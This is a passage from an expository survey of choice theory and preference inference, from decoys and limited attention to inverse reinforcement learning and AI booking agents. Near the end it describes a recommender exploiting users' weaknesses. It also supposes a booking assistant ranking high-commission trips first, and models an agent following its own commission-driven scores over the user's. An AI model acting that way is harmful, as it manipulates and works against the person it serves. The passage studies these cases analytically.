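Other reversals are harder to defend. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely showed MIT students a magazine advertisement offering an online subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, or both for $125. Nobody chose print alone, 84% chose both, and 16% chose online. When Ariely removed the print-only offer, the share choosing both fell to 32%. Marketing researchers call an option like print-only a *decoy*, because it is clearly worse than another option and makes that option more popular.

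Random errors of the kind behind the Luce rule cannot produce this result. In a random utility model, anyone who rates the double subscription highest of the three offers also rates it above the online-only subscription, so adding an offer can never increase another offer's share.

Rewording the options can have a similar effect, even when the menu stays the same. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which describes the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

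People also choose differently as rewards get closer. In a 1995 experiment, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered people a choice between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. Of 36 people, 34 switched from the larger reward to the smaller one as both delays got shorter. Someone who chooses this way can pick the larger reward well in advance, then want to switch when the smaller one is close.

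Cycles are common too. Manzini and Mariotti's *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* cites an experiment in which 64% of people produced at least one cycle among only three options. It also cites a study of grey jays, which had to enter a tube to reach raisins. Every bird preferred one raisin at 28 cm to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one raisin to the three. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several decades of research and finds that many such violations are connected and follow systematic principles, so they are not just noise around a ranking.

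### Describing the options more finely

A defender of orderings can reply that the observer described the guest's options too coarsely, because taking the last apple is different from taking an apple when another remains. If she prefers taking an apple when another remains to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, she has chosen the best available option both times.

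But this reply works for any choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that if the description of each option included every feature of the decision, each option would be available only once. A log of a thousand bookings would then contain no two menus with a trip in common, so the bookings could not violate any axiom or help to predict one another.

Redescribing options can still leave some choices inconsistent if the observer first names the feature that matters. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat one option on two menus as two different options only if the menus differ in that feature. For the guest, the feature is whether she would be taking the last apple. An apple from a basket of two and an apple from a basket of five therefore count as the same option. If she took one from the basket of two but nothing from the basket of five, her choices would still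 be inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that this does not answer Sen, because an observer can pick the right feature only by knowing what the guest cares about.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) leave the options as they are and add a list of choices that a norm forbids. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm forbids taking the last apple, so she takes the best option it allows. This seems closer to how she would explain herself. But an observer who could invent norms after seeing her choices could suppose that they forbade everything she didn't take, and any ranking would then fit.

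When someone else will choose for a person, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of an option would carry over. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for you, so colour belongs in the option's description. Features of the act of choosing, such as who chooses and when, do not carry over and are left out. By this test, a window seat is part of Ines's trip, but its place at the top of the search results is not. The rudeness of taking the last apple is also left out, since the guest does nothing rude if her host puts it on her plate. A host who had only seen her refuse the apple would wrongly leave it in the basket.

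### Models that add a process to a ranking

An observer can instead leave the options unchanged and assume that people have a ranking but apply it imperfectly or indirectly. *Bounded Rationality in Choice Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2024) surveys many models of this kind. Four of them show how much the observer's conclusions depend on the assumed process.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) record each choice together with a pair (A, f), where A is the menu and f is the *frame*. A frame is something observable that affects the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as the order of a list, a deadline or a default. Suppose Ines gives the train a value of 10, the flight 8 and the coach 5, and adds 3 to whichever option the website has preselected. She books the flight if it is preselected, because its value rises to 11, but she books the train if the coach is preselected, because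 the coach's value rises only to 8.

She sometimes picks the train and sometimes the flight from the same three trips, and an observer has to know which box was ticked to see that she takes the flight only when it is the default. The observer still has to decide whether the tick is irrelevant. If the ticked trip came with free cancellation, the extra 3 could be a good reason to book it. If nobody records the frames, the model rules out no choices, because some set of hidden frames can explain any of them.

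**Limited attention.** In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume that a person has a complete, transitive ranking but applies it only to the options she notices. Their one restriction on attention is that removing an option she hasn't noticed does not change what she notices. For example, someone who reads only the first page of search results meets this restriction, because removing a result from page two leaves page one unchanged.

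That restriction is enough to infer some preferences. Suppose Ines picks the train when a flight and a coach are also available, but picks the flight once the coach has sold out. She must have noticed the coach, or its disappearance would have made no difference. Since she still took the train, she prefers it to the coach. Her choices fit the model if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

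Under this model, an observer can therefore infer preferences only from reversals. If Ines's choices satisfied the weak axiom, the observer could infer nothing about her ranking, because she might notice only the trip she books. The observer loses a lot by dropping the assumption that people look at everything, but could recover some of it with evidence about what she saw.

In Manzini and Mariotti's model of shortlisting, a person eliminates options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. They imagine a commuter with three routes to work. Route C is the shortest, followed by A and then B. B has less traffic than C, but she finds the other pairs too hard to compare on traffic. She eliminates routes by traffic first and then takes the shortest one left. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. When all three routes are available, she eliminates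 C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

Choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy expansion consistency and a weaker version of the weak axiom. Under the weaker version, if she picks x over y both from the pair and from some large menu, she never picks y from a menu in between. The model therefore allows cycles but still rules out many other patterns of choice. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a variant in which a traveller drops any hotel that costs more than another with more stars, and stress that each procedure needs its own rule for inferring preferences from choices.

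*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) allows a person to have several rankings, and counts a choice as explained if at least one of them ranks it best on the menu. Luce and Raiffa's diner needs two rankings, one for good restaurants and one for the rest. But *n* − 1 rankings can explain any choices among *n* options, so two are always enough for three options. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

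The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a rough guide at best. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to look greedy, follows a simple rule. But with eight slices, explaining her choices takes three rankings, none of which reflects her motive.

### A relation that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel rank options without guessing at the process behind a person's choices. Their relation, P\*, ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the menu or frame. If a traveler sometimes books the flight and sometimes the train when both are available, P\* leaves the two unranked.

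P\* has no cycles, however erratic the choices, provided the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. Suppose it ranked the train above the flight, the flight above the coach, and the coach above the train. Ines would have to choose one of the three, but she could not choose the flight because the train is available, the coach because the flight is available, or the train because the coach is available. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. It relies on her choice from a menu of all the options in the cycle, so P\* could have a cycle if Ines had only ever chosen from pairs.

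The relation P\* need not be transitive. Suppose that, when offered two options at a time, Ines picks the train over the flight, the flight over the coach, and the coach over the train. When offered all three, she picks the train. P\* ranks the train above the flight and the flight above the coach, but it does not rank the train above the coach or the coach above the train, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

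A single contrary choice removes a ranking from P\*, and no later choice can restore it. P\* is therefore likely to have more gaps as the record of choices grows longer and more varied. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if P\* covered every conceivable situation, people might be so inconsistent that it would give almost no guidance. They let an observer set aside some choices, such as those made in confusing conditions, but want the observer to justify doing so.

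Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any relation that makes a comparison not in P\* must sometimes rank another available option above one the person chose. But P\* leaves some odd gaps. A shopper might choose strawberry jam over any other single flavour, or over nothing, but walk away when the shop offers thirty flavours. P\* then does not rank strawberry jam against nothing, and Bernheim and Rangel think either ranking is defensible. P\* also leaves an apple and nothing unranked for the polite guest, though anyone who knew her reason would give her the apple.

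Masatlioglu and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the relation can give a definite but wrong ranking. They imagine a customer who looks only in a supermarket's first aisle, which holds two products. Whenever the shop has product y, it puts y there and moves x to the second aisle, because both come in large boxes. The customer therefore never buys x when y is in stock, and P\* ranks y above x even though she prefers x.

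Her other choices reveal this. From all four of the shop's products she picks z. When y sells out, x takes its place in the first aisle, and she switches to x. When z sells out too, she switches to the fourth product. By the rule for limited attention, she prefers z to y and x to z, and so x to y. Bernheim and Rangel define menus by the information available to the person, so they could reply that x was never on her menu. But a sales record doesn't show which aisles she visited.

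### What an assistant could conclude from four bookings

Suppose Ines can travel by flight (x), train (y) or coach (z), and her assistant has a record of one booking from each possible menu of two or three of these trips. The last column gives one possible account of what she noticed.

| Trips on sale | Ines books | Trips she may have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, train | Flight | Flight only |
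| Train, coach | Train | Both |
| Flight, coach | Flight | Flight only |
| Flight, train, coach | Train | All three |

A traveller books the flight when the only alternative is the train or the coach, but books the train when all three are on sale. No single ordering fits these choices. This is the decoy pattern, in which adding the coach makes the train more attractive. Shortlisting cannot explain the choices either, because it satisfies expansion consistency, which would require her to book the flight from all three. Two rankings can explain them, as they can any choices among three options, but the two rankings need not agree about any pair.

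The cautious relation ranks both the flight and the train above the coach, because she never books the coach when either is available. It leaves the flight and the train unranked, because she has booked each when the other was available.

The attention model supports only one of these conclusions. Removing the coach from the full menu changes her booking from the train to the flight, so she must have noticed the coach and preferred the train to it. No other removal of an unchosen trip changes what she books, so the flight could be anywhere in her ranking, even last. As the table shows, she could like the train best, then the coach, then the flight, and still make these four bookings if the website listed all three trips side by side but opened on a full-page offer for the flight whenever the menu had only the flight and one other trip. P\* would then rank the flight above the coach, even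 though she likes the flight least.

Under both methods, the assistant can be fairly confident that it shouldn't book the coach when the train is available. When only the flight and the train are available, neither method ranks them, so the assistant has to ask her or find other evidence. The choice is harder when the train has sold out. Repeating her earlier booking of the flight is safe under the cautious relation, but it could be the wrong trip under the attention model.

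More bookings from the same website would not settle this, because she would make the same choice from the same page. The assistant could instead show her the flight and the coach together, make sure she has looked at both, and ask her to choose. If she picks the flight, she probably prefers it. If she picks the coach, the cautious relation will no longer rank the two, unless the assistant has reason to discard the earlier booking as one she made without seeing the coach.

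## Separating what people want from their mistakes and beliefs

Models of limited attention and shortlisting each assume a particular process that turns a person's ranking into choices. An assistant might try to learn both Ines's ranking and the process by watching what she does for long enough. Machine learning researchers began with an easier case, in which the person makes no mistakes, and found that even then behaviour leaves much about the person's preferences undetermined.

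### From behaviour to a reward

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* finds a reward that would explain an observed policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for doing this when the observed agent behaves optimally. The method suits tasks that people can demonstrate more easily than describe, such as scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that used it to infer travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

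The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell called *degeneracy*, is that many rewards make the same policy optimal. If every trip has a reward of 0, anything Ines does is optimal. Multiplying every reward by five also leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to break ties, but other rewards fit the data equally well.

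Other ambiguities lead to wrong predictions. Suppose Ines can reach Milan by changing trains in Lyon or in Zurich. Each train on the Lyon route gives her a reward of 3. On the Zurich route, the first train gives her 2 and the second gives her 3. She therefore goes through Lyon, for a total of 6 rather than 5. An observer could add 4 to the reward for the first Zurich train and subtract 4 from the reward for the second. Both routes keep their totals, so the altered rewards explain her behaviour just as well.

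Now suppose engineering works divert the Zurich train to Lyon. Ines still takes the ordinary Lyon train, because the diverted one would give her only 2 + 3 = 5. But under the altered reward, the diverted train gives 6 + 3 = 9, because she collects the extra 4 and never reaches the leg where it is subtracted. The observer would wrongly predict that she boards the diverted train. Computer scientists call such changes to the reward *reward shaping*. In general, an observer can assign any number h(s) to each situation s, then change the reward for each step by adding the discounted expected value of h in the next situation and subtracting h(s).

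Watching Ines on a day with diversions would rule out the altered reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent chooses noisily in a known way, as in the Luce rule, its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

### The same choice from different beliefs

A man who drinks poison because he thinks it is water does not prefer poison to water, but his behaviour alone may not reveal what he believed.

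Suppose Ines pays €20 extra for a refundable ticket. She might think there is a 10% chance she will have to cancel and mind losing the fare as much as losing €300, or think there is a 50% chance and mind it as much as losing €60. In both cases the chance multiplied by the loss is €30, which is more than the €20 she paid, so both explain the purchase. But an assistant that knew the true chance was 10% should buy the refundable ticket only in the first case, because in the second the refund is worth just €6 to her.

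Opposite preferences can even explain the same choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker player who holds a full house and must either call or fold. Only one pair of cards in her opponent's hand could beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win a large pot and think, given his confidence, that he will win.

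The problem gets worse when an observer also has to infer how much the person cares about the future. In an environment with ten situations and two actions in each, a policy consists of ten probabilities, but the rewards, beliefs and discount rate behind it involve roughly 200 unknown numbers. Rawat and Rust explain that economists therefore often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who made that assumption would conclude that the man wanted poison.

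An observer who knows what someone wants can instead infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their choices of serve direction to estimate how they thought each direction affected their chances. Conversely, an observer could learn what the poker player wants by watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards. But this works only if she acts sensibly on what she wants and believes.

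### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. They also suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation could not help.

Even then, any reward fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person does. Three pairs of planner and reward are especially easy to construct.

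| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ines does, 0 for anything else | Copy her, including her mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ines does, 0 for anything else | Anything she would not do |
| Does what Ines does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

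All three pairs predict Ines's behaviour perfectly, so an observer who only wants to forecast her bookings can use any of them, but an assistant that acts on the reward needs the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward. Since every reward fits Ines's behaviour, the assistant cannot rule that reward out.

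Watching Ines in another environment could remove the ambiguity about Lyon and Zurich, but not this one, because a planner can specify her behaviour in every environment, and the same problem then arises.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. In any pair that fits Ines, applying the planner to the reward gives her policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into any pair in the table. For instance, one line could define a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. The shortest program for each of the three pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

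Reversing a reward is just as easy. Suppose the sensible account is that Ines likes comfort and pursues it with a few lapses. Her behaviour fits equally well if she hates comfort and her planner selects actions that work against what she wants, with the same lapses. Written as a program, the second account is longer only by the code for two minus signs. A strict rule in favour of shorter programs might favour the sensible account, but the difference is only a few symbols, and the exact lengths depend on the programming language.

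Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if longer running times also count against a program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but an observer could get around this by using one of those pairs for half of all situations and another for the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is much more complex than the three in the table, partly because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such effects make a sensible account complicated, but a full description of the behaviour would already include them. The shortest way to describe what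 Ines does might still be to state what she wants and how she goes wrong, in which case the sensible pair would be the simplest. The argument about reversed rewards is stronger because it does not depend on the conjecture.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but an empty starting state and a law listing every event would fit the same events, and nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics. The comparison gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. But physicists can test rival laws with new experiments, whereas no experiment on Ines's behaviour can distinguish two planner–reward pairs that agree about everything she would ever do.

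### Normative assumptions

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives several examples of assumptions that help separate what people want from their mistakes and beliefs. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a person's unconscious prejudices should not count as part of what they want. Gorman and Armstrong compare such assumptions to the labelled examples that help a learning program make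 sense of unlabelled data. They think a full list would be far too long to write by hand, and that programmers already add some assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious" errors in data.

Treating people as perfectly rational is a normative assumption too, and so is treating their mistakes as random noise, as reward models do. The theorem shows that an assistant's conclusions about preferences depend on assumptions that no amount of behavioural data can confirm. It does not show that inferring preferences is hopeless, and the practical question is which assumptions give good results.

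### Allowing for false beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for two specific kinds of error. Its program models many possible people who differ in what they like, what they believe, how noisily they choose and how heavily they discount the future. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of these people the observed behaviour probably came from.

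The discount curve reproduces the switch Kirby and Herrnstein observed as rewards got closer. If a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for about $3.23, so the larger sum looks better when both are about a month away. A *naive* person does not foresee the switch, while a *sophisticated* person does and may avoid the temptation.

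Evans and colleagues tested the program on a simple map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. One diner takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A naive person who preferred the cafe could well do this, whereas someone who simply wanted donuts would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start. Another diner reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids that donut store. She may have been avoiding temptation or, if the noodle shop on her way was closed, she may have wanted noodles and wrongly believed it was open. The program gives each explanation a probability.

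In another test, a diner ate donuts twice and once took the longer route to the cafe. A program that treats errors as noise would infer that the diner prefers donuts, but the program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the diner prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them also thought the diner preferred the cafe, which is barely distinguishable from an even split given the margin of error of seven points.

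Their other experiments give clearer support. In one, 120 people saw evidence that the first two diners preferred the cafe, then rated explanations for what the diners did. The explanations they rated highest were giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence, and the three most common kinds were also the three most likely according to the program. But since the diners were invented, nobody could check what they really wanted. The experiments show that the program uses some of the same normative assumptions as people, which is useful, but people could all be wrong in the same way.

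### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person who makes mistakes is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer knows what kind of mistakes the person makes. They used simulated people because nobody has a record of real people's true rewards to compare the results with.

A rational planner values each situation by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow, given the best available action. Chan and colleagues altered one part of this calculation at a time. They simulated noisy people by making the choice of action random, optimists by inflating the chances of good outcomes, and short-sighted people by looking only a few steps ahead, as well as people who were especially averse to losses. They then tested how well an observer could identify the true reward from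 64 possibilities in small, randomly generated environments. With enough data, every type of irrationality except loss aversion made the true reward easier to identify at some strength.

Their driving simulation shows why. A rational driver merges into the same gap whether she cares a lot or a little about speed, so watching her doesn't reveal which. A driver who looks only a few steps ahead merges normally if she cares little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot.

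This test had four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. Pure guessing scores log 4, about 1.386. The observer scored 1.383 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, barely better than guessing. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

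Random errors can help for a similar reason, because how often Ines chooses one option over another then indicates how strongly she prefers it, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

### The cost of a wrong model of error

These benefits disappear if the observer is wrong about the kind of mistakes people make. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as making only random errors, the observer could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a small reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An observer who assumes her errors are random concludes that the closer reward is nearly as large as the distant one, or larger.

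An approximate model of a person's bias was often good enough. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one who assumed the person's mistakes were random. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, such as planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future heavily, did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. This is encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

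Skalse and Abate studied the same risk mathematically. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so the important question is whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward.

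### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some mistakes go away with experience. On her first few trips to Milan, Ines may try the coach to find out what it is like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about the preferences of such a person from her choices, without seeing how much she enjoyed them. The answer depends on how she learns.

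Suppose first that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find an option that is on average nearly as good as the best one, just by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on her total loss.

But the observer may learn nothing about the other options. A traveller who always takes the train may value only the train, or may value all the trips equally. Her choices are optimal in both cases, so no method can tell the two apart, however many times she takes the train. If the train sold out, the observer would not know what to book instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the observer's error in estimating the rewards need not shrink.

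The observer can do better if Ines chooses noisily and her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Her choices then increasingly follow the Luce rule, so the observer can infer the gaps between rewards from how often she chooses each option. Her early experiments distort these frequencies, but less so as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's error that shrinks over time if Ines learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often. The observer has to know how noisy her choices are, and the bound is weaker if she rarely picks some option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture a stronger guarantee for predicting her choice probabilities, but have not proved it.

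Both results assume that experience eventually corrects all errors except random ones. They do not cover Evans and colleagues' example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumed that people end up choosing well would conclude that this person wants to smoke.

### Evidence besides behaviour

The obvious way to find out whether the smoker wants to smoke is to ask. Ines could likewise mark the bookings she considers mistakes, which would give her assistant some of the labelled examples that Gorman and Armstrong have in mind. If she says she booked the coach by accident, the assistant can reject any explanation in which the coach was exactly what she wanted.

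But such judgments are not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people which choices were rational in Allais's problem. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research found that the order of questions affects what people say about their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. So Ines might give an assistant a different answer about her mistakes if it worded the question differently. She is likely to be more reliable about a wrong date or a misread fare than about whether she takes too few risks.

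An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. If the poker player followed a written procedure that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called whenever it was above 50%, she would seem to want the money. But the observer would have to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" was really that estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is harder with a brain, which has no labels.

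Researchers can instruct language models to follow particular priorities, which allows a kind of test that is impossible with people. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different sets of priorities and had them play three games about shared resources. They estimated the models' preferences along with their decision errors, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, and estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. These results support estimating preferences and errors together, although a method that works on instructed models may not work on people.

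A system that learns about people's mistakes can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video recommender designed only to get users to watch to the end. Five features of each video appealed to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, exploited the user's weaknesses. A recommender with full information about the user succeeded about 77% of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. One that always picked the video the user would like best succeeded only 46% of the time but left users better off, with an average score of about 3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and work backwards. Their model assumes that appealing to weaknesses never benefits the user, so it was bound to favour that conclusion. But a booking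 assistant that earns commission could exploit users in a similar way. If it learned that Ines tends to click on whatever comes first, it could list the options with the highest commission first.

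## Artificial agents that choose on a person's behalf

A website that ranks trips for Ines leaves the choice to her, but an agent that books the trip has to know her ordering, or have a good guess at it, before it acts. She could describe what she wants, but people leave things out of instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. Her past bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers, which she didn't think to mention.

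### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent while able to look back at those choices. Afterwards they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the first 13 choices, another received only the instructions, and both predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to take care because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked for them.

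The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is small but very unlikely to be chance. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%. A standard economic model that assumed expected utility with random errors used the choices about as well as the agent did, predicting 75%.

Two past choices did as well as the instructions when they came from hard questions, which had no obvious answer, or from questions that tested for Allais patterns. Two choices from easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout, brought the agent only to 68%. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the agent learns little about a particular person from the answer. An assistant could likewise learn more from asking Ines about two close decisions than from a long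 log of obvious ones.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on each person's first 13 choices, an agent that saw only this text predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. They also worked for a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which predicted 74% of the new choices with them. The instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's.

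### Who gains from which method

The choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, the instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation must be luck, since one extra correct prediction out of 13 raises a person's score by almost eight percentage points.

Allais patterns explain part of the rest. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern, up to four, lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that someone who maximizes expected utility only has to explain how much different sums are worth to them. Someone who departs from expected utility also has to explain how they treat probabilities, which may be harder to put into words than to act on.

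Participants also decided which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were inaccurate. On average, those who picked the agent that used instructions thought it was ahead when it was behind. Those who picked the agent that used choices were right on average that it was ahead, but greatly overestimated its lead. The test was hard, because nobody could have known which agent would happen to do better on 13 questions. Still, the result gives designers little reason to assume that users will know which method suits them.

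People also had trouble judging their agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without checking back. In two of the parallel runs, a weaker model represented some of the employees. The median price was $12, and for the same item the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these two runs and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

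Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. But in another experimental market, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results depended heavily on who had written an agent's instructions, and that people differed in their ability to make an agent pursue their goals.

One of Anthropic's agents bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but preferring that snowboard to others didn't mean he wanted a second one. Ines's past bookings could mislead an assistant in the same way if it had no information about what had changed since she made them.

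### Using both kinds of evidence

An agent can have both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two may conflict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the two sources led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. So two assistants with the same information about Ines could book different trips because their developers had trained them differently.

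*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much a particular user cares about each feature of the options, then updates that estimate statistically after every choice. Across seven datasets on transport, vehicles, consumer goods and finance, this method was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than simply showing a language model the past choices, and never significantly worse.

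An agent can often match a person's choices without having learned that person's ordering. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that agents matched their users best in situations where people mostly agreed with one another, so the description of the user mattered least. Better evidence comes from comparing predictions based on a person's own choices with predictions based on somebody else's. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a language model predicted customers' decisions better from their own earlier choices than from a single set of choices used for everyone.

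### Separating the person's scores from the agent's

Even an agent that knows Ines's ordering might not always follow it. Suppose her scores under the Luce rule, which makes choice probabilities proportional to scores, are 4 for the train and 1 each for the flight and the coach. The assistant has scores of its own, which are 4 for the coach, because it pays the highest commission, and 1 each for the other two. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, studies an agent that follows the person's scores with probability α and its own the rest of the time. If u is the person's score for an option and v is the agent's,

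The probability of choosing x from menu A is α × u(x) / (the sum of u over A) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (the sum of v over A).

He calls α the agent's *compliance* and calls the similarity between the two sets of scores its *alignment*. The table gives the probability of each booking when α is one half.

| Trips on sale | Booking | By Ines's scores | By the assistant's scores | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
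| All three | Train | 4/6 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| All three | Flight | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/12 |
| All three | Coach | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/12 |
| Train and flight | Train | 4/5 | 1/2 | 13/20 |
| Train and flight | Flight | 1/5 | 1/2 | 7/20 |

The odds that the assistant books the train rather than the flight are 2.5 to 1 when all three trips are on sale, but fall to about 1.86 to 1 when the coach sells out. Neither Ines's scores nor the assistant's own would produce this change alone. While the coach is available, the assistant usually books it when following its own scores, so most of the train and flight bookings come from when it follows Ines's, which favour the train over the flight by 4 to 1. Once the coach sells out, the bookings based on the assistant's own scores split evenly between the train and the flight, which pulls the overall odds towards 1 to 1.

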